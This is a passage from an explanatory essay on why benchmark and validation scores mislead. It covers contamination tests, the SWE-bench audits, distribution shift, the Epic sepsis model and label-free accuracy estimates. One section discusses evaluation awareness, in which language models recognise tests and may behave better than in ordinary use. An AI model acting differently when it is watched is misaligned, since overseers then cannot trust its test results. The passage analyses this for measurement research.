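A detection is therefore only as good as the examiner's evidence that the reference set is unseen and well matched, and a clean result is no certificate. Zarzecki and colleagues also applied dataset inference to three model families with undisclosed training data. Google's Gemma 3 was the only one it did not flag on the GSM8K training questions, and they infer that Google probably didn't train on them. After seven misses out of seven on MedQA, that seems too generous. (Training on those questions would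 have been legitimate anyway, since GSM8K's makers published them for the purpose.)

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most models behind an interface don't provide the probabilities these tests need, and proposes a test that uses only text. The examiner poses the same problem in several separate sessions and measures how much the solutions vary, because a memorised solution should keep recurring. But an easy problem with one obvious solution will also produce solutions that vary little.

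### Getting a model to recite the test

A model sometimes writes out questions from the test itself. Researchers have long tested for this by giving a model half of a question and asking for the rest, but that half may make the rest guessable. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for questions they never supplied. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a different test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with all its options or context and the reference answer, allowing only differences in spacing and capitalization.

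They did this in November 2026 for 20 benchmarks and four public *base models*, which are language models before the later training that turns them into assistants:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K, leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
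| MATH-500, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Same, leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

Baidu's ERNIE model wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order, including a misspelling of "example", which it could hardly have done without training on them. WinoGrande is an exception among the benchmarks because its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models "leaked" 12 to 15% of it, which Qin and colleagues rightly don't count as evidence of training on the benchmark.

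The adjusted score shows how much of the original depends on leaked questions, but it doesn't estimate what the model can do. In the last row of the table, ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. Marking every leaked question wrong caps that score at about 20%, however good the model is. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not recite. That may reflect real ability, or ERNIE may have trained on those questions too without reciting them.

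The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a recitation test can miss a small leak. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, models trained on a few copies of MATH hardly ever produced its answers, even when given the questions, although their probabilities had changed. Recitation is probably also harder to provoke in a finished assistant, which has been trained to stop after answering.

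In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, with GPT-5 adapting its approach as it went. GPT-5 knew the correct fix, so another model checked that it hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID. OpenAI concludes that all three had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, but it doesn't report how many tasks were contaminated, so the audit doesn't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

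The audit's best-known figure, 59.4%, is the share of faulty tasks among 138 that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. It doesn't measure contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82, or roughly 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify. The rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, because the auditors had picked tasks that models failed.

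Faulty tests lower scores, but contamination can offset this effect, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the name that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which involved Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning correctly connected it with Django 4.1. But the model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without having seen the test.

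OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and stopped models from looking up fixes during the test. The paper acknowledges that models may still have memorised the fixes in training, since the fixes are older than the models.

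Wu and colleagues explain that comparing a model's repair with the original is an unreliable test for memorisation. A good programmer may arrive at the same repair from the description alone, and a model that has memorised the idea may write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that tests written by coding agents shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference versions, but adds that this doesn't prove there was no contamination.

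Wu and colleagues instead test whether the model has seen the repository. They choose snippets of code that recur in it, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context. They then give the model the beginning of each snippet and count how many it completes exactly. Suppose a model that had never seen the repository would complete at most 10% of such snippets. The probability that it would complete 12 or more out of 50 is then at most about 0.3%. They also use the repository's public history to check whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If so, they count the task as contaminated.

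On three models with known training data, this gave an AUC of around 0.9, meaning that a contaminated task scored higher than a clean one about 90% of the time. A positive result shows that the fix was probably in the training data, but not that the model remembers it. When Wu and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than a fifth on medium-difficulty tasks. They attribute the fall to contamination, but the flagged tasks may also have been easier, in which case removing them would lower the scores even of a model that had not seen the fixes.

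### Fresh questions

Evaluators who can't determine what a model was trained on can test it on new problems. GSM1k, an early example from 2024, is a newly written set of problems designed to match GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. A model that has learned the arithmetic should score about the same on both, while one that has memorised GSM8K should score lower on GSM1k.

The comparison involves two samples, so it has a wider margin of error than a single score. Take an invented model that gets 90% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 86% on 1,000 fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is

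√( 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,319 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000 ) = 0.0137

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or 4.0 ± 2.7 points. The true difference probably lies between 1.3 and 6.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 200 fresh questions the margin would be 5.1 points, and the same drop would be inconclusive.

Memorisation is still only one possible cause of the drop. Suppose the model has seen none of the questions, but a tenth of the fresh ones need an extra step. If it gets half of those and 90% of the rest right, its fresh score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. That accounts for the entire drop, and someone comparing the two sets by eye could easily miss the difference in difficulty. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference either, because it covers only the random variation from sampling questions. Engstrom and colleagues found that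 a slight mismatch in difficulty between two sets of photographs explained much of an eleven-point drop.

The best check is to test a model that can't have been trained on either GSM8K or the fresh questions, for example one trained before GSM8K appeared. If its score also falls by four points on the fresh questions, they are probably harder. But the older model may be much weaker, in which case the extra difficulty may affect its score differently. Equal scores on the two sets wouldn't rule out memorisation either, because easier fresh questions can hide it.

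Changing existing questions keeps the subject matter closer to the original benchmark. MaxxBench, a benchmark from October 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They take this as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the familiar versions. The drops are similar in size, which would also happen if the altered tasks were harder.

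The evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro is more specific. When asked to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though nobody had told it any ranges. Qin and colleagues had another model look for such cases in K3.1 Pro's normal work and found them in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A difference in difficulty can't explain why a model states rules it was never given, though an automatic judge can mistake a lucky guess for recall.

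When benchmark questions are dated, an examiner can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff without writing new ones. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates for this purpose. A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended, provided that the stated cutoff is right and covers any later rounds of training. But the older and newer problems are different, so a lower score on the newer ones could have causes other than memorisation, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes. Testing several models with different cutoffs would give better evidence. If each model's score dropped at its own cutoff, a change in difficulty would be an unlikely cause, because it would affect all the models at the same date.

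Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models released before and after AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older problem set that every model in the study could have seen, and checked whether models released after the competition scored higher than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and the team doesn't rule out modest contamination. A significant difference would also have been ambiguous, because later models may have had more practice at competition problems in general.

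### When the gap closes

Some researchers try to undo contamination instead of replacing the benchmark. To suppress memorised answers, they change how a contaminated model picks its words, and then compare its average score with that of a clean version of the same model. If the averages match, they conclude that they have recovered the model's real ability.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a treated model can match the clean model's average score without matching its performance on each question. Suppose the clean model solves each of two questions half the time, while the contaminated model has memorised both and always solves them. After treatment, the contaminated model always solves one and never solves the other. Its average is now 50%, the same as the clean model's, but its success rate on each question is as far from the clean model's as before.

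Hou and colleagues recommend asking each question many times to estimate the probability of a correct answer, then averaging the absolute differences from the clean model's probabilities. In the example, this gives 50 points instead of zero. This measure can also mislead when the clean model is weak. On GSM8K, the clean version of one Llama 2 model failed nearly a quarter of the questions on every attempt, so a treatment that made the contaminated model fail everything would appear to work perfectly on those questions. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. They report that, by this measure, earlier treatments restored much less than the averages had suggested.

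All of this requires a clean version of the model, which researchers can make for an experiment but someone auditing a commercial model almost never has. The auditor has to compare the model's average scores on old and fresh questions instead, and opposing effects can also cancel out in those averages. If memorisation raises the score on the old questions by four points and their greater difficulty lowers it by four, the two scores will be the same.

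## Why does distribution shift undermine a validation score?

A validation score averages a network's performance over the validation set, so it depends on how common each kind of input is there. If those proportions change after release, the network's average performance changes too, even if it does as well as before on each kind of input. This can happen even when the developers have not overfitted to the validation set and no test questions have leaked into the training data.

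A hypothetical classifier labels 95% of day images and 60% of night images correctly. Its validation set is 90% day images, but half the images it processes in use are night images. Later, a new camera lowers its night accuracy to 40%.

| | Share of night images | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 10% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| In use | 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
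| In use, new camera | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

The network scores 95% on one kind of image and 60% on another. The first kind makes up 90% of the validation set, so the validation score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In use, the two kinds are equally common, so the score is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The score drops 14 points because the mix of images changed, even though the network is no worse at either kind.

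### Reweighting the validation set

The developers can predict the 77.5% without labelling any new images if they know that half of the images in use are night images. They weight each validation image by the share of its kind in deployment divided by that kind's share in the validation set, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images. The weighted score is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 95% + 0.1 × 5 × 60% = 77.5%.

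This method is called *importance weighting*. Write p(x) for the probability of an input x in the source distribution, q(x) for its probability in deployment, and ℓ for the network's loss. Then

deployment risk = E_p[ (q(x)/p(x)) × ℓ ]

where E_p is the average over the source distribution. The formula works because p(x) cancels, which leaves the average loss over q. It assumes covariate shift, in which only the frequency of the inputs changes.

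The weighted score is less precise than the original. If the validation set has 10,000 images, half of the weighted score depends on 1,000 night images. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 3,600. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the weighted losses, gives a margin of 6.8 points instead of 1.4, because each night error now counts five times.

If the validation set has no night images, the weight for night images is 0.5 divided by zero, and there are no night errors to apply it to. The developers know only that the network gets 95% of day images right. Its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on how it does at night.

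The new camera causes the same problem in a less obvious way. Reweighting still gives 77.5%, which is ten points too high, because the developers counted only how many images were tagged day or night. The source data contained no images from the new camera. If the developers had compared the images themselves instead of the tags, p(x) would have been zero for the new ones. In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for whole images, and a program that estimates their ratio will usually return a number even where the true ratio doesn't exist.

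### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may be missing when the network is used to help make the diagnosis.

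Suppose half of the lesions in a validation set are cancerous, and doctors have marked 90% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones in ink. A network that classified lesions as cancerous only when they were marked would be 90% accurate. In a clinic where half of the lesions are cancerous but none are marked, it would classify every lesion as harmless, so it would be 50% accurate and miss every cancer.

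Importance weighting doesn't reveal this, because nine in ten of the unmarked validation lesions are harmless and the network also scores 90% on those. The absence of ink in the validation data was evidence that a doctor had seen nothing suspicious, but it no longer means anything in the clinic. The relation between input and label has therefore changed, while importance weighting assumes that it stays the same.

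A network that uses the shortcut can even get a higher validation score. D'Amour and colleagues explain that the ink may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, such as the patient's history, so a network must use the ink to get the best possible score on the source data. A developer who compares two networks on such data will tend to keep the one that relies on the ink.

### Equal scores, different networks

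Training on the marked lesions pushes every network toward using the ink. But D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data with the same procedure can still behave differently in deployment. They call a procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks with nearly equal held-out scores. Those networks may behave quite differently on other data, and the developer can't tell from the scores which one they have.

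Researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the standard validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The researchers then tested the copies on artificially damaged versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated ones, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If those accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were probably about 11 points apart. The standard scores did not help identify which copies would do best on damaged images, because none of the correlations between the two sets of scores was distinguishable from zero.

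Other shifts had less effect. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of these images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. But the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and networks that are usually wrong can disagree often without any of them being more accurate than the others.

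The team's medical example is closer to real use than the extreme test of heavily pixelated photographs. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, each with different random starting weights in the last stage of training. Results varied more between networks on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set. Small samples produce more variation, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. A similar experiment with ten skin-condition networks was less conclusive. Only one of four skin types showed variation that chance didn't easily explain (p = 0.03), which is unremarkable after four tests.

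A larger validation set from the same source would not solve the problem, because it would contain no images from the new camera either. Retraining can also change how a network behaves in one clinic while its validation score stays the same, so a check on the old network doesn't cover the retrained one.

### Confidence under shift

When accuracy can't be measured in deployment, the network's confidence is not a reliable substitute, because calibration, like accuracy, is an average over a distribution. A network that gave 91.5% confidence for every image would be perfectly calibrated on the day-night validation set. In deployment, it would still give 91.5% confidence but get 77.5% of images right.

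The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The examiner sorts n predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (group size / n) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

For the network just described, all the predictions fall into one group, and the error rises from zero to 14 points.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. They tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw class scores by a single number, chosen on the validation set to make confidence match accuracy. It worked on images like those in the validation set, but the calibration error rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks (an *ensemble*)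 gave better calibration under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. With most methods, classifiers trained on handwritten digits still gave confident answers when shown pictures of something else entirely.

In the later experiment with retinal networks, two of the networks had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. An examiner who finds that a network is well calibrated on a new camera therefore can't assume that another copy of the network is too.

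### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, developed by the health records software company Epic Systems. It scores patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version, from 2018, is a logistic regression, and the second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but the difficulties come from the data, so a neural network could have them too.

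*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC for telling patients with sepsis from those without it was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

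At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of sepsis cases.

Epic responded that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that such a low threshold suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The lack of tuning might explain the low AUC, but the threshold can't, because AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

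Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives another explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed alerts that came after an intervention. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, only based on a different definition. The drop to 0.63 therefore doesn't measure distribution shift alone, because the labels and the timing changed as well as the patients.

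A model's score can depend heavily on when its predictions are made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the first version in three ways on the same 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 with every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, after also excluding predictions made after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Some of the fall may also occur because the hospital's records contain less about a patient at that earlier point.

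A model's performance can also depend on the mix of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

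Hospitals can train the second version on their own records, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it in live use through 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's figures held up well this time, but all four systems had tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how well it would perform untuned. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases.

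The hospitals had similar AUCs but needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the same scores had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUC of 0.89 was for the definition used in training, and under that definition it fell to 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall AUC was higher partly because 68% of the encounters were emergency patients who went home, only 0.3% of whom had sepsis. Telling such patients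 apart from very sick ones is easier than finding sepsis on a ward, and it accounts for much of a model's AUC.

The way a study counts predictions can also change the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tested the untuned second version on 31,951 stays. The AUC was 0.86 using one peak score per stay, but averaged 0.62 when each hour's predictions were checked against the following eight hours. The hourly method also produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour window, but they trained the model locally and combined the hours differently. A hospital that gets a lower AUC than a published one should check how the study defined sepsis and counted predictions before attributing the gap to differences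 in its patients.

### Models that age

A model used in only one place can also lose accuracy over time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied this with 32 datasets and four types of model, one of them a small neural network. The models predicted temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares. For each pairing of model and dataset, the team simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model some days or months later. They then divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training.

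The study reports degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the errors became more variable. A network trained on only three months of weather had errors that rose and fell with the seasons, because most of the year was missing from its training data.

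The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how much worse a model had to get to be counted as degraded. The fifteen airports and eleven shares are also not independent examples, and the study includes no image classifiers or language models. In the Massachusetts hospitals, Dutta and colleagues found no decline over almost six months.

A trained model doesn't change by itself, so its expected error stays the same as long as the joint distribution of inputs and labels does. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ageing is separate from data drift and that its true causes lie in the models. They deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, but something in the data must still have changed, even if a chart of the target didn't show it. For share prices, the cause may be that a model built from decision trees can hardly predict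 a price above the range it was trained on, so it will eventually fail on a steadily rising share. The study does support the narrower claim that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed.

### When the ranking carries over

Validation scores can be far too high and still be used to pick the right network. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data across a wide range of models. The correlation held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task of judging the position of objects. The type of model, the amount of training data and the length of training made little difference to it. Recht and colleagues had seen the same pattern on their new ImageNet images.

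The result is compatible with underspecification, and the figures from D'Amour and colleagues show both patterns. Besides ResNet-50, they tested a larger network first trained on a much bigger set of photographs. It scored 86.2% on ImageNet, about ten points more than ResNet-50, and 52.0% on ObjectNet, 26 points more. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. A validation score is therefore a fair guide when one network is clearly better than another, but not when the candidates differ by a tenth of a point.

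The correlation also doesn't give a network's accuracy in use, because reading that off the line requires knowing where the line runs for the shift in question, which takes labelled data from deployment for at least a few networks. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. They tentatively explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way the input features vary together. A network that relies on a shortcut such as surgical ink could even score higher than another network in validation but lower in the clinic.

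### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing a language model can itself cause distribution shift. If the model detects signs that it is being tested and responds differently as a result, its score measures its behaviour in tests, not in ordinary use. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity and trained here to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the probe reached an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This is evidence that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that their behaviour does. An AUC of 0.7 is also modest for the best of many layers, and the probe may be detecting ordinary differences in style, which caused false alarms in dataset inference.

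If a model behaves differently on tasks it recognises as tests, a larger benchmark won't correct the error in its score. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks that look like tests and in 5% of all others. A benchmark made up only of tasks that look like tests will measure 1% however many it contains, and reweighting can't help because the benchmark has no examples of the other kind. An examiner can look for a difference by giving the model the same tasks in two forms, one worded like a benchmark and one like a real user's request. But if the results are the same, the model may have recognised both as tests.

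## Can accuracy on live data be estimated without labels?

The operator of a deployed network usually has labelled data from before deployment and a growing set of unlabelled live inputs. Several methods use both to estimate live accuracy, but each assumes something about how the live data differ from the older data, and unlabelled inputs can't fully confirm that assumption.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment can be determined without labels only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in deployment. This is true even when the source distribution and the frequency of each input in deployment are known exactly.

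A small invented clinic shows why. Let x = 1 if a patient has a cough and y = 1 if the patient has an infection. The network predicts an infection for every patient with a cough and for nobody else. In the source data half the patients cough, and the network is wrong 20% of the time. In deployment 62.5% of patients cough, which could have happened in at least two ways:

| | Source | Live, covariate shift | Live, label shift |
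|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Infected, among those with a cough | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Infected, among those without | 30% | 30% | 53.3% |
| Infected, overall | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Network's error rate | 20% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

Under covariate shift, the clinic sees more people with coughs, but the same proportion of them are infected as before. Under label shift, the infection has spread, but infected patients cough as often as before. The network's accuracy has risen in one case and fallen in the other, but the unlabelled data are identical in both, so no analysis of them can show which has happened. If P(Y|X) may change in any way, the live error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

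The general proof uses the same idea. If two versions of P(Y|X) fit everything the examiner knows but differ on some inputs, one can always construct a classifier whose error differs between them. With two classes, the classifier can choose, for each of those inputs, the label that is less likely under the first version than under the second. The differences may cancel for a particular network, but the examiner couldn't tell that without labels.

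According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mostly made strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and methods for estimating performance commonly assume that only the inputs shift and P(Y|X) stays the same. In practice, changes from different sources can happen together. For example, a clinic might start seeing older patients in the same month that a software update starts recording their weight in the wrong unit.

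### Average confidence

A network's average confidence in its live answers is one estimate of its live accuracy. The estimate is correct if the network is calibrated on the live data, or if its overconfidence on some inputs cancels its underconfidence on others. A network calibrated on the clinic's source data would be 90% confident about patients with a cough and 70% confident about the rest. Its average live confidence would be 82.5%, which implies an error rate of 17.5%. That error rate is correct under covariate shift, but five percentage points too low if the infection has spread.

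A variant called *difference of confidences* starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the validation data and the live data. This corrects for a network's overconfidence, but it assumes that the network is overconfident by the same amount after the shift.

Both methods can fail when a network relies on a shortcut that doesn't work on live data. The network from the previous section classifies a skin lesion as cancerous only if a doctor has marked it in ink. It correctly classified 90% of the marked validation lesions and 90% of the unmarked ones, so a calibrated version would be 90% confident every time. In a clinic where nobody marks lesions and half are cancerous, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is 50%. Both methods would estimate its accuracy at 90%, and any other method that uses only the confidences would also fail to detect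 the change.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues propose counting how many confidences fall below a threshold instead of averaging them. Their method, *Average Thresholded Confidence* (ATC), sets the threshold t on the validation set so that

share of validation inputs with s(x) < t = validation error

and then estimates

live error = share of live inputs with s(x) < t

Here s(x) is a score for how sure the network is about input x, such as its confidence in its chosen class.

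For example, a network classifies eight of ten validation images correctly, with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 72, 60 and 55%. ATC can set its threshold at 70%, because the number of validation images below it (two) equals the number of errors. On ten live images, the confidences are 98, 94, 88, 81, 75, 69, 66, 58, 52 and 45%. Five are below 70%, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 73%, and difference of confidences gives 70%.

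ATC sets the threshold so that, on the validation set, the number of wrong answers above it equals the number of right answers below it. It assumes that these two numbers are also equal in deployment, so the images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the network gets wrong.

The score can also be the negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) shows that ATC's estimate depends only on how the score ranks the network's outputs. With two classes, the common scores rank the outputs identically and so give the same estimate. The choice of score therefore matters only with three or more classes.

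Garg and colleagues use a toy model to show when the balance holds. In a version with invented numbers, a classifier combines two clues. The reliable clue always points to the right class, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 4. The spurious clue has a strength of 1 and sometimes points to the wrong class. When the clues conflict, the classifier follows the stronger one, and its confidence depends on the difference between them. It is therefore wrong in the quarter of conflicting cases where the reliable clue is weaker than 1. ATC sets its threshold at a difference of 0.5 so that the same share of conflicting cases, those where the reliable clue is between 0.5 and 1.5, falls below it. When the clues agree, the classifier is always right and its confidence is always above the threshold.

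If conflicts rise from 20% of cases to 80%, the true error rises from 5% to 20%, and so does ATC's estimate. In Garg and colleagues' simulation of this kind of shift, ATC's estimates stayed accurate, but those based on average confidence or agreement between networks did not.

ATC fails if the reliable clue weakens. If that clue's strength never exceeds 1 in deployment, the classifier gets every conflicting case wrong, but its confidence falls below the threshold in only half of them. In the other half, the spurious clue outweighs the reliable one by enough to keep confidence above the threshold. If the clues conflict in 80% of cases, the true error is 80% and ATC estimates 40%.

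Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the improvement varies more widely in their main results. Compared with agreement between two networks, ATC with the entropy score reduced the average error by a factor of about 1.7 to 2 on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, the factor was almost 8 for newly collected and hand-drawn images, but only 1.3 for artificially damaged ones.

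### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data with different random seeds and estimate the error rate as the share of live inputs on which they disagree. Jiang and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and showed that the estimate is accurate on average if the networks are calibrated in a suitable sense.

For example, 80% of such networks might answer "cat" and 20% "dog" for each photograph in a group. If the networks are calibrated as a group, 80% of these photographs show cats. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single network is wrong if it says "dog" for a cat or "cat" for a dog, which also happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

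The estimate is too optimistic when networks make the same mistakes. Two networks that both rely on surgical ink will agree that an unmarked cancer is harmless. On ObjectNet, pairs of the ResNet-50 copies from the previous section disagreed 51% of the time, which gives an estimated accuracy of 49%, but the copies were right only 26% of the time. Training with different seeds changes some of a network's mistakes, but the copies still tend to share the mistakes that come from their training data.

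This method also requires a second network trained in the same way. A developer can train one with roughly double the total compute, but an outsider with access to only one finished network usually can't.

### The largest disagreement a rival can reach

An operator deciding whether to keep using a network may care more about how high its error could be than about its likely error. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) estimate an upper limit on the error by training a second classifier, called a *critic*, to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on live ones. The critic's *disagreement discrepancy*, Δ, is its rate of disagreement with the network on live inputs minus its rate on source inputs.

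If the critic always gave the correct answers, its disagreements with the network would be the network's errors, so

live error = source error + Δ(network, correct answers)

The last term is unknown without live labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic reaches a discrepancy at least as large, because the critic is trying to make the network look bad and the correct answers are not. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

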